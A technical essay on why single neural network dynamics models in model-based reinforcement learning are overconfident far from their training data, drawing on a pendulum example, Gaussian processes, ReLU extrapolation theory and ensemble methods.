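# Why a single neural network dynamics model is overconfident far from its training data

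## Learned dynamics models and the two kinds of uncertainty

A dynamics model is a function that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. Engineers sometimes derive one from the laws of physics. When the physics is too complicated to write down, a computer can learn the function from recordings of the system in motion. In robotics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards), the learned function is now often a neural network. The network returns a specific prediction for every input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. Standard training gives it no way to flag those predictions as guesses, so a controller that relies on it can treat them as if they were well supported by data.

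### One pendulum

A rigid pendulum hangs from a hinge, and a small motor can push it either way. Its state $s$ consists of the angle $\theta$ from hanging straight down and the angular velocity $\omega$. The action $a$ is the motor's torque. A sensor reads the state twenty times a second, and each pair of consecutive readings, together with the torque applied between them, makes one transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Ten minutes of running yields about 12,000 transitions.

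Learning the dynamics from them is essentially ordinary supervised learning, as Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out in their survey of the field. State and action go in, the recorded next state is the target, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions come close to the targets. (Many implementations predict the change in state instead. Adding the current state back gives the same thing.)

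Now suppose the task is to swing the pendulum upright. Model predictive control (MPC) does this by planning a short sequence of actions, applying the first one, and planning again. In the simplest version, random shooting, the planner draws perhaps 1,000 random sequences of twenty torques, each covering one second of motion. It gives the model the current state and the first torque, feeds the predicted state back in with the second torque, and carries on to the end of the sequence. That chain of predictions is a rollout. The planner adds up the reward along each rollout (high near upright, low elsewhere), keeps the best sequence, applies its first torque, reads the sensor and starts over. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, write the quantity that the planner maximises as

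$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde f}\,[\,r(s_\tau,a_\tau)\,],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $T$ the planning horizon and $\tilde f$ the learned model. The expectation is over whatever distribution of future states the model produces.

Replanning limits the damage from a bad model because each sensor reading replaces a predicted state with a real one. It does not improve the choice among the 1,000 sequences, which depends only on predictions.

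### What the network outputs

A deterministic network outputs one predicted next state. With $w$ for the network's parameters, its training minimises the squared error over the $N$ recorded transitions:

$$L_D(w)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|\,s_{n+1}-\tilde f_w(s_n,a_n)\,\big\|^2 .$$

Chua and colleagues treat this network as a special case of a probabilistic model, one whose predicted distribution has all its mass on a single point. Under that distribution, the expected reward in the planner's formula, $\mathbb{E}[r(s_\tau,a_\tau)]$, reduces to $r(\hat s_\tau,a_\tau)$, the reward at the predicted state $\hat s_\tau$. In this sense, the planner treats the prediction as certain, although the network's output contains no measure of confidence.

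Minimising squared error is mathematically the same as fitting a Gaussian distribution whose variance is fixed at one. Chua and colleagues reject, I think rightly, the idea that this gives the network an implicit variance, because the fixed value doesn't correspond to any real uncertainty.

It would stay at one even with infinite data, and it is the same at every input, so it cannot be used to tell a well-recorded swing from one the pendulum has never made.

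A second limitation of squared error is that it trains the network to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, even if the system never reaches that mean. If the pendulum is balanced exactly upright in a draughty room, it falls left half the time and right half the time, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two, a pendulum that stays upright. Moerland and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a transition function whose outcomes form several clusters, where the trained network predicts the mean of all the outcomes.

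A probabilistic network outputs the parameters of a distribution, usually the mean $\mu_w$ and covariance $\Sigma_w$ of a Gaussian. Its usual loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which up to constants is

$$L_P(w)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\mu_w-s_{n+1}\big]^{\top}\Sigma_w^{-1}\big[\mu_w-s_{n+1}\big]+\log\det\Sigma_w ,$$

with $\mu_w$ and $\Sigma_w$ evaluated at $(s_n,a_n)$. In one dimension, each transition contributes $e^2/\sigma^2+\log\sigma^2$, where $e$ is the prediction error. The first term makes it expensive to pair a large error with a small variance, and the second makes a large variance expensive in itself. The two balance when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error. If predictions of angular velocity near some state typically miss by 0.1 radians per second, the best variance there is 0.01.

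So the variance output learns how much recorded outcomes scatter at recorded inputs. Chua and colleagues warn that its values are arbitrary for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning states and actions unlike those in the training data.

### Noise and ignorance

The scatter that a probabilistic network learns is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system itself, such as draughts in the room or jitter in the sensor. More data improves the estimate of this randomness but does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the dynamics that comes from limited data. It shrinks as the right data arrives, and it can be large even where there is no randomness.

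Suppose the air around the pendulum is still, the sensor is perfect, and all 12,000 transitions come from small swings within 30° of hanging. Gravity pulls the pendulum back towards the bottom with a strength proportional to $\sin\theta$. A model that used $\theta-\theta^3/6$ instead (with $\theta$ in radians) would match that pull to within a tenth of one per cent across the whole recorded range. At 150°, however, the true value is 0.5 and the cubic gives −0.37. Past about 140°, the cubic has the wrong sign, so the model predicts that gravity lifts the pendulum towards upright. A planner searching for low-effort ways to raise the pendulum would favour trajectories that rely on this error, which is an example of model exploitation.

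One transition recorded at 150° would show which of the two functions is correct, while another 12,000 small swings would hardly help. A variance fitted to the scatter at small angles gives no information about which is correct, because that scatter is practically zero under either function. Chua and colleagues accordingly say that a probabilistic network trained in the usual way captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

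### What a report of ignorance looks like

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that keeps a probability distribution over functions rather than settling on one. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, used Gaussian processes as dynamics models, with a squared-exponential kernel. The kernel is a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together:

$$k(x,x')=\alpha^2\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(x-x')^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}(x-x')\big).$$

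Here $x$ combines state and action, $\alpha^2$ is the prior variance (the uncertainty before any data), and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the squared length scales, one for each input dimension. A length scale is roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially. After training on $n$ transitions, the variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\sigma_f^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}\big(K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I\big)^{-1}k_* ,$$

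where $k_*$ lists the kernel values between $x_*$ and each training input, $K$ holds those between the training inputs themselves, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance. The two kinds of uncertainty therefore have separate terms: $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for noise, which this model assumes is the same everywhere, and $\sigma_f^2$ for ignorance.

The first term in the formula equals $\alpha^2$, and the second is the reduction in variance due to the training data. Every entry of $k_*$ decays towards zero as $x_*$ moves away from the training inputs, so the reduction vanishes and $\sigma_f^2$ returns to $\alpha^2$. With a single training point, $\alpha^2=1$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2=0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.10 at the point itself, 0.80 one length scale away and 0.99 at two. The mean prediction also reverts to the prior mean. Deisenroth and Rasmussen trained on changes in state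 with a prior mean of zero, so their model predicts no change far from the data, with the full prior variance.

The length scale determines how far a query must be from the data before the model becomes uncertain. If the pendulum's length scale in angle is 0.5 radians, a query at 150° lies more than four length scales from the nearest recorded swing, and the variance is back at its prior value. If the length scale is 10 radians, one recorded swing at 30° cuts the standard deviation at 150° to less than a quarter of the prior. The model would then be confident at 150°, and it could be badly wrong. Deisenroth and Rasmussen chose length scales by evidence maximisation, picking the values that made the recorded data most probable. But one can't tell from those data whether the dynamics vary faster somewhere else.

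The choice of kernel matters just as much. With a periodic kernel, the variance falls again one full period away from the data, which is right for an angle but wrong for the position of a cart. With a linear kernel, the variance grows without limit. Moerland and colleagues show a Gaussian process fitted to three observations whose predictions are clearly wrong on one side. Its 95% band widens there, though they note that the band is not completely correct either. A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate therefore depends on its assumptions, but a deterministic network gives no such estimate at all.

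### Model bias, from 1997 to 2017

Roboticists encountered this problem well before deep learning. In 1997, Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* argued that "it is at least as important that a function approximator predicts its own ignorance" where data is missing as that it interpolates well where data is plentiful. Schneider tested this on a simulated cart that had to reach a goal quickly without dropping the pole balanced on it. He fitted a Bayesian form of locally weighted regression to 50 data points from gentle balancing and gave the same model to two planners.

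One planner treated the model's predictions as exact. It moved the cart safely from 12 units away but crashed when it started further out, because the model's best path strayed far from the recorded pole angles and angular velocities. The other planner averaged over the model's predicted distribution. A wide distribution included some probability of failure, which carried a penalty of a million, so this planner stayed within the region the data covered. Starting 17 units away, it reached the goal on its first attempt at a cost of 12,393, keeping the pole within 0.13 radians of vertical. Two more rounds of data reduced the cost to 6,270. The comparison is clean because both planners used the same model and initial data, but it covers only one simulated task and doesn't involve a neural network.

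In *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Atkeson encountered this problem on a real robot arm that had to swing up a pendulum held in its hand. He concluded that planners amplify modelling error because they exploit any error that makes a plan look better. He let the planned trajectory deviate from the learned model but penalized the deviation. With a penalty weight of zero, the model had no influence and learning failed, while too high a weight made planning fail. The exact value made little difference over a broad range in between, and the arm succeeded on its third trial.

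The general fault became known as model bias, the assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment accurately enough. Deisenroth and Rasmussen cite Schneider and *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Atkeson and Santamaría, 1997) on this problem. They explain it with a few noise-free transitions that several functions could have produced. If the model uses only one of these functions, its long-term predictions away from the data are "essentially arbitrary, but they are claimed with full confidence".

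The PILCO algorithm passes a Gaussian distribution over states through its Gaussian process at every step and minimises the expected cost. Its cost function is $1-\exp(-d^2/\sigma_c^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the target and $\sigma_c$ sets the width of the target zone. In one dimension, a prediction exactly on target has an expected cost of 0 if it is certain and 0.67 if its standard deviation is $2\sigma_c$. For a prediction $3\sigma_c$ from the target, the same standard deviation lowers the expected cost from almost 1 to 0.88, because the system might land closer than predicted. Minimising expected cost therefore discourages risk near the target but makes unfamiliar options more attractive far from it.

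PILCO learned to swing up and balance a real cart-pole from 17.5 seconds of experience. This was strong evidence for the algorithm as a whole, but the result alone doesn't show how much of the success was due to its uncertainty estimates and how much to its exact policy gradients.

Gaussian processes need more computation as the dataset grows and scale poorly to high-dimensional states. The squared-exponential kernel also assumes smooth dynamics, but the dynamics are not smooth when a robot's foot strikes the ground. Nagabandi and colleagues (2017) instead used deterministic networks with MPC and random shooting. Chua and colleagues report that this approach controlled systems of higher dimension than Gaussian processes could feasibly model. *Model based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics*, the researchers' own Robohub article on the approach, reports that minutes of data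 from random actions were enough for simulated and real robots to learn to follow trajectories.

A controller can therefore do well with a model that has no uncertainty output. The disadvantage appeared mainly early in learning, when data was scarce. Chua and colleagues attribute the poorer data efficiency of deterministic models to overfitting at that stage. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) repeats that diagnosis and describes networks that capture predictive uncertainty as the generally preferred choice. It singles out ensembles of probabilistic networks as particularly successful. In these ensembles, each network's variance represents noise, and the disagreement between networks represents lack of data.

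## Theory of what a network predicts far from its data

The sine and the cubic in the previous section agree on small swings and disagree on larger ones. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states the general result formally. For any finite window of data, infinitely many processes agree on the window to any fixed tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it. A network's predictions outside the window therefore depend on its architecture and training. Theorists have worked out the form of these predictions for the most common architectures.

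### Straight pieces

Many networks use the ReLU activation, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, passes the result on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trace what follows from this, layer by layer. For any particular input $x$, some units are on and the rest are off. Write $\Sigma_k$ for the diagonal matrix with a one for each unit of layer $k$ that is on and a zero for each that is off. A network with two hidden layers then computes

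$$f(x)=W_3\Sigma_2\big(W_2\Sigma_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3=Vx+a,\qquad V=W_3\Sigma_2W_2\Sigma_1W_1 ,$$

where $a$ collects all the constant terms. As long as no unit switches, $V$ and $a$ stay the same, so the network is affine there (linear plus a constant).

Each unit is on to one side of a boundary and off on the other, which gives one linear inequality per unit. The inputs that share a pattern of on and off units therefore form a convex region, the intersection of half-spaces. There are finitely many patterns, and so finitely many regions. Convolutional layers, skip connections and average or max pooling preserve this structure.

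Four hidden units are enough to see it in the pendulum. Let its true angular acceleration be $-10\sin\theta$ (ignoring friction and the motor), and let the data cover $\theta$ from −1 to 1 radian. The network

$$f(\theta)=9.59\,\sigma(-\theta)-9.59\,\sigma(\theta)+2.35\,\sigma(\theta-0.5)-2.35\,\sigma(-\theta-0.5)$$

has slope −9.59 in the middle and −7.24 beyond half a radian on either side. Its error is at most about 0.2 anywhere in the recorded range. Above $\theta=0.5$, no unit ever switches again, so the slope is −7.24 at 1 radian, at 3 and at 300.

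The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so a ray from the origin cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. This is Lemma 3.1 of Hein and colleagues, and the argument also works for a ray that starts at a recorded state.

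*Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds a reason why the last region often begins near the data. Training moves the boundaries between regions to where they reduce the error on the data, and nothing causes more boundaries to form outside the data. The outermost regions therefore extend indefinitely, and each keeps the affine function that the network fitted at the edge of the data.

### Confidence in classifiers

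Hein and colleagues studied classifiers, which sort inputs into $K$ classes. A classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, $e^{f_k}/\sum_r e^{f_r}$. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. They proved in Theorem 3.1 that, for almost every direction $x$, the probability of one class at the point $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

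In the last region, every score changes linearly with $\alpha$. The score with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin, so softmax gives its class a probability approaching one. If two classes start with equal scores and the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence rises from 50% to above 99.99% within twenty units. The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect such a tie.

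Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, does not help, because the gap still grows without limit. The researchers also multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until their classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. They always succeeded. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, between 8 and 10 for two trained on small photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. (A training remedy of their own raised the factor on three of the four datasets but did not remove the effect.)

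Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently. Their scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}.$$

Far from every training point all the bumps vanish, all the scores go to zero, and softmax gives every class the same probability. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives a distance at which this has happened. Let $r_{\min}$ be the distance to the nearest training point and $\alpha$ the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

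$$r_{\min}^2\ \ge\ \frac1\gamma\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)} .$$

With two classes, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=10$, both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51 at any point more than 2.5 units from the data. The bumps have the same form as the squared-exponential kernel in PILCO's Gaussian process, and both models revert to a default prediction far from the data because these functions shrink toward zero with distance.

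Hein and colleagues left open whether a class of neural networks could have a similar guarantee. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) later combined a classifier with a second network trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proved that the combined model's confidence falls as inputs move away from all the training data.

### From classifiers to dynamics models

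The lemma about rays applies unchanged to a dynamics model, because each component of the predicted next state is an output of the network. In the last region along a ray, each component is an affine function of the current state and action. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves directly for regression that a feedforward ReLU network converges to a linear function that depends only on the direction of travel.

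The theorem about confidence does not apply to a deterministic network, which has no softmax and outputs no probabilities. Such a network is overconfident in the sense described in the previous section, because it outputs a single state and the planner treats that state as certain.

Probabilistic networks often output the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive. If the network uses ReLU, the log-variance is also linear far enough along any ray. Unless the line is flat, the predicted variance either grows exponentially or shrinks exponentially towards zero. If the log-variance falls by one unit for every extra radian per second of angular velocity, then ten radians per second further out the variance has dropped by a factor of about 22,000, although the model has no data there. On another ray the slope might be positive and the predictions would look suitably uncertain,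 but only because of how the variance happened to vary near the edge of the data.

An RBF network would not solve this problem in regression. Its output goes to zero far from the data, so a model trained on changes in state predicts that the state will not change. Unlike a classifier's equal probabilities, which are a recognisable sign of ignorance, a predicted change of zero looks the same whether the system is at rest or the model has no data.

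### How soon the predictions straighten out

Lemma 3.1 does not give the distance at which the last region begins, and its argument fails for an infinitely wide network, which can have infinitely many regions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a rate of convergence for the infinitely wide case in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*.

Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

$$\Theta(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_w f_w(x),\,\nabla_w f_w(x')\big\rangle ,$$

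where $w$ stands for the network's parameters. The kernel measures how much a small training step that changes the prediction at $x'$ also changes the prediction at $x$. In general it shifts as training proceeds. In the NTK regime, however, it stays fixed. This regime is an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random parameters with a particular scaling, and trains by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. Averaged over the random starting parameters, the fully trained network then predicts

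$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y ,$$

with $X$ the training inputs and $Y$ their targets. As Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, point out, this is exactly the mean prediction of a Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$. That Gaussian process would also supply a variance, which the network does not output.

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues covers a ReLU network with two layers of weights, trained with squared error in this regime. Take a point $x_0=tv$ at distance $t$ from the origin in direction $v$, and move a further distance $h$. There is a constant slope $\beta_v$, which depends on the direction and the training data, such that

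$$\left|\frac{f(x_0+hv)-f(x_0)}{h}-\beta_v\right|<\epsilon\qquad\text{for } t=O(1/\epsilon).$$

The slope can change along the ray $tv$ because the units have constant terms. A unit with weights $u$ and constant $b$ is on at $tv$ when $t\,u^\top v+b>0$, or equivalently $u^\top v+b/t>0$. As $t$ grows, $b/t$ shrinks, so only units with $u^\top v$ close to zero can still switch. Their share falls in proportion to $1/t$, so doubling the distance halves the bound on how far the slope can be from its final value. The factor multiplying $1/t$ in that bound depends on the data, so the theorem alone doesn't give the distance at which a particular model's slope gets close to its final value.

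Xu and colleagues looked for that distance by experiment, using networks with two or four layers and widths from 64 to 512. They trained them on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions, in over 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings. For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions and took about 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the data and continuing for ten times the data's range. They then fitted a straight line to each set of predictions and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation the line explains. They report $R^2$ above 0.99 in every case in the main text, but in more than 96% of cases in the appendix, which is the safer figure.

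That is strong evidence that the predictions are nearly straight over long distances, both at ordinary widths and in the infinite-width limit. It is weaker evidence about their shape just outside the data. If a prediction stayed flat for the first tenth of the stretch and then rose in a straight line, $R^2$ would still be 0.997, even though that first tenth reaches a full data range beyond the edge. The plots in both papers are more informative about this region. Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sinusoid, a straight line and a parabola, and found that the networks typically continued the local trend at the boundary of the data.

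### The pendulum at three radians

Suppose a network has learned $-10\sin\theta$ almost perfectly between −1 and 1 radian, and outside that range it continues in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge. At $\theta=1$ the acceleration is $-10\sin 1=-8.4$ and the slope is $-10\cos 1=-5.4$. At 3 radians, close to upright, the network predicts $-8.4-5.4\times2$, or about −19.2, while the true value is −1.4.

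| Angle (radians) | True acceleration | Prediction with edge slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −8.4 | −8.4 |
| 1.5 | −10.0 | −11.1 |
| 2.0 | −9.1 | −13.8 |
| 3.0 | −1.4 | −19.2 |
| 4.0 | +7.6 | −24.6 |

Half a radian outside the data, the error is about 11%, which a controller that replans could probably tolerate. At 3 radians the prediction is almost fourteen times too large. At 4 radians the pendulum has passed the top and gravity pulls it onwards, but the model still predicts a strong pull back.

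Summing the model's predicted pull from the bottom to the top gives an energy for reaching upright that is about 75% above the true value. A planner with a weak motor might therefore wrongly rule out the swing-up as impossible. The cubic in the previous section had the opposite error and made upright look easier to reach than it is. Straight-line extrapolation can produce either kind of error, depending on the direction and on where the data stop. If the recordings had continued to 2 radians, the slope at the edge would have been +4.2 and the prediction at 3 radians −4.9, which is still wrong but much closer.

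The four-unit network from earlier predicts −22.9 at 3 radians, because its slope beyond the data is the average slope of its last piece, not the slope at the edge. There are no recordings at 3 radians, and the two models' predictions differ by 3.7 there, but both models are accurate over the recorded range.

### When a straight continuation is correct

Some dynamics are linear, such as a pendulum's angle, which increases by roughly $\omega\,\Delta t$ over a short time step $\Delta t$. A ReLU network could in principle learn that relation well enough to apply it at any speed. Xu and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that a two-layer network in the NTK regime converges to the true function everywhere as the training data grow, if that function is linear and the training distribution covers every direction from the origin (a cube around the origin is enough).

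The condition on directions matters in practice. When the researchers held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to only positive or only negative values, errors outside the data became much larger, even though the target was still linear. Data from a robot recorded only while moving forwards is restricted in this way.

Changing the inputs can also make a nonlinear problem linear. If the pendulum network receives $\sin\theta$ instead of $\theta$, its target is −10 times the input. At 3 radians $\sin\theta$ is 0.14, well inside the recorded range, and the prediction is correct. But $\sin\theta$ alone doesn't distinguish hanging from upright, so an engineer might supply $\cos\theta$ as well. The cosine is above 0.54 in all the recordings but −0.99 at 3 radians. The data then don't cover every direction, so the theorem no longer applies.

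Xu and colleagues tried the same idea on a dynamics problem, using a graph neural network to predict the velocities of three bodies under gravity. This kind of network applies the same small networks to every pair of bodies. With raw positions and masses as inputs, it extrapolated poorly to distances and masses outside the training range. Extrapolation improved when they supplied the gravitational term (mass times displacement over distance cubed) as an input, although the term added no information beyond the positions and masses. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) similarly suggests merging neural networks with symbolic models. This works to the extent that engineers already know the form of the physics, but they often use a learned model because they don't know it.

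### Other activations and normalisation layers

Swish and GELU are smooth alternatives to ReLU. Swish multiplies its input $z$ by a sigmoid to give $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is 4.97 at $z=5$ and −0.03 at $z=-5$, compared with 5 and 0 for ReLU. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* notes that its proof depends only on how the activation behaves for very large inputs, so it also covers swish and leaky ReLU. A swish network has no sharp boundaries between regions, but its predictions still approach a straight line far from the data.

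Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, and the same paper proves that a tanh network extrapolates to a constant. Neither activation can continue a periodic function. How soon a tanh network levels off depends on its weights. A unit that computes $\tanh(0.5\,\theta)$ doesn't reach 0.995 until $\theta=6$, so a network of such units could follow its edge trend well past the data before levelling off. If the pendulum model levelled off at its edge value of −8.4, its error at 3 radians would be 7.0, compared with 17.8 for the straight line. Its prediction would be less extreme, but the model would still give no indication that it was a guess.

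Layer normalisation has a similar effect in ReLU networks. It subtracts the mean of the unit values in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. Making the input ten times larger makes the values roughly ten times larger, and the division cancels this out. Ziomek and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence without layer normalisation, some finite training set exists for which the expected prediction is unbounded. They also proved that adding even one normalisation layer anywhere in such a network keeps the expected prediction within a finite bound at every input, for any training set.

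Their printed formula for this bound grows with the square root of the largest target. That can't be right as it stands, because in the NTK regime doubling every target doubles the expected prediction. The conclusion survives, however. If $C$ is the upper limit of $\Theta(x,x)$, $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta(X,X)$ and $n$ the number of training points, the standard kernel argument gives

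$$|\mathbb{E}f(x)|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{C\,n}{\lambda_{\min}}}\;\max_i|y_i| .$$

This guarantee is loose. With the pendulum's 12,000 transitions and a modest $C/\lambda_{\min}$ of 100, it allows predictions over a thousand times the largest target, and near-identical transitions would make $\lambda_{\min}$ far smaller. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers the worst case and may not be tight on average. They also show that the bound depends on how the network was trained, because some parameter settings that minimise the training loss give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation.

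In their experiments, the predictions of finite networks with a normalisation layer levelled off quickly outside the data, wherever they placed the layer. On a protein dataset, they trained on molecules with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. The standard network's $R^2$ (a measure of accuracy) dropped from 0.58 on small proteins to 0.31 on large ones. With normalisation, it dropped from about 0.60 to 0.50.

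Extreme predictions evidently caused some of the damage, and normalisation reduced it. But a bounded prediction can still be wrong, as Ziomek and colleagues say. The relation between angle and angular velocity is linear, so a network whose predictions level off would get it wrong, and a plain ReLU network would do better.

### Moderate distances, bounded states and finite networks

Most of these theorems describe a limit that a physical system may never reach. A pendulum's angle repeats after a full turn, and a robot's joints have stops. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. When they projected their enlarged noise images back into the valid range, the ordinarily trained networks still assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of them. So overconfidence can occur in a bounded domain, but the evidence here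 is an experiment on inputs chosen to provoke it.

A rollout can also predict states the real system could never reach, because nothing holds its predictions to physical limits. If the affine function in an outer region multiplies some deviation by 1.1 at each step, the deviation is 6.7 times larger after twenty steps. A planner can therefore evaluate the network much further from its training data than the real system ever goes.

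A network's extrapolation also depends on where the training data lie relative to the origin. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues concerns points far from the origin, with the data nearer to it. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) considers a test point at the origin, with all the training data far away, and finds quadratic rather than linear behaviour. A gap in the middle of the data may therefore need a different analysis from the region outside it.

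High-dimensional inputs are another exception. The proof that networks without normalisation can be unbounded relies on a training set in which every pair of inputs points in broadly similar directions. Ziomek and colleagues observe that such a training set is very unlikely in high dimensions, where most pairs are close to perpendicular. They connect this observation with the finding that networks given high-dimensional inputs tend to revert to a constant.

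*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) suggests measuring distance from the training data by the network's gradients rather than its inputs. On this view, extrapolation fails when a new input depends on gradient directions that the training data did not cover. A network trained on handwritten digits was more accurate on printed digits whose gradients resembled those of the training set. This might explain why networks handle some unfamiliar-looking inputs well, though the test involved classifying digits, not predicting dynamics.

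Extrapolation can also be stable at moderate distances from the data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives explicit rates for stable extrapolation by polynomials and deep networks, which hold over a distance that depends on how regular the true function is. It also cites growing evidence from scientific applications that trained networks often generalise much further than pessimistic guarantees imply. Such guarantees require an assumption about the true dynamics beyond the data, which the recordings cannot confirm, just as they could not confirm the Gaussian process's length scale.

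## Theory of why the training loss does not teach ignorance

The pendulum model that continues in a straight line beyond its data predicts −19.2 at 3 radians, where the true acceleration is −1.4. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this because of the form of the loss. Write $x_n$ for the $n$-th recorded state and action, and $y_n$ for the recorded outcome. Squared error and the Gaussian likelihood loss both have the form

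$$L(f)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_n),\,y_n\big).$$

This sum depends only on the function's outputs at the $N$ recorded inputs, so two functions that agree at those inputs have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. The sine and its straight continuation are one such pair.

Suppose an engineer adds an output that should be 0 where the model has data and 1 where it does not. The model has data at every recorded transition, so the correct output is 0 throughout the training set. A network that outputs 0 everywhere fits these labels perfectly, but so does one that switches to 1 just beyond the recorded swings, so minimizing the loss does not favor the second network.

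Testing the model on held-out transitions does not break the tie, because they come from the same small swings as the rest.

Training still selects one particular function. The architecture and gradient descent favour functions that continue in a straight line beyond the data, and many engineers also add a penalty on large parameters. None of these depends on whether the data support the prediction at 3 radians.

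### A variance output away from the data

A probabilistic network could in principle output a large variance wherever its mean prediction is unreliable. Its loss for one transition, $e^2/\sigma^2+\log\sigma^2$, penalizes overconfidence, but only at inputs where the training data contains a transition.

Suppose the recorded noise is greatest at the bottom of the swing, and the network learns a log-variance of −6 at $\theta=0$ and −8 at $\theta=1$. If the log-variance continues in a straight line, it reaches −12 at 3 radians. The standard deviation there is 0.0025, while the mean prediction is wrong by about 18, or roughly 7,000 standard deviations. This error adds nothing to the training loss because the data has no transition at that angle, but a single one would add more than 50 million.

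With the opposite slope, from −8 at the bottom to −6 at the edge, the log-variance rises to −2 and the standard deviation to 0.37. That looks more cautious but is still far too small. To match the error, the noise variance would have to grow more than 350-fold for every radian beyond the data.

Chua and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in practice. When they evaluated their networks at unfamiliar states, the variance occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity. Their remedy was to keep the log-variance $v$ between a lower bound $v_{\min}$ and an upper bound $v_{\max}$, using two smooth steps:

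$$v'=v_{\max}-\mathrm{softplus}(v_{\max}-v),\qquad v''=v_{\min}+\mathrm{softplus}(v'-v_{\min}),$$

where $\mathrm{softplus}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$ is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to 0 for large negative $z$. Small penalties keep the two bounds near the lowest and highest variances in the training data.

Chua and colleagues report that this helped significantly. In the pendulum example, bounds of −8 and −6 would raise the standard deviation of 0.0025 to about 0.02 and lower the one of 0.37 to about 0.05. The planner no longer receives absurd variances, but the upper limit is the largest noise variance in the training data, which is unrelated to the size of the error in an unfamiliar state. In a Gaussian process, the upper limit is the prior variance, which represents ignorance rather than noise.

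### Why separately trained networks disagree

If several functions fit the data equally well, a single network learns only one of them. Training a second network from different random parameters will usually produce another. Comparing the two can show where the data do not determine the prediction, which neither network can show alone.

For infinitely wide networks in the NTK regime, a formula shows where the difference comes from. If $f_0$ is the function that a network computes before training, the trained network computes

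$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

At a recorded input, the prediction equals the recorded target, whatever $f_0$ was. Elsewhere, the formula removes only the part of $f_0$ that the kernel can reconstruct from the values of $f_0$ at the recorded inputs. The rest of $f_0$ remains in the prediction and differs between networks because their starting parameters were random.

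Chua and colleagues also train each of their five networks on its own bootstrap sample, $N$ transitions drawn at random, with replacement, from the $N$ recorded ones. About 37% of the recorded transitions are missing from any one sample. In a small test, they trained two networks on 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with none between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The networks agreed near the data and tended to disagree far from it.

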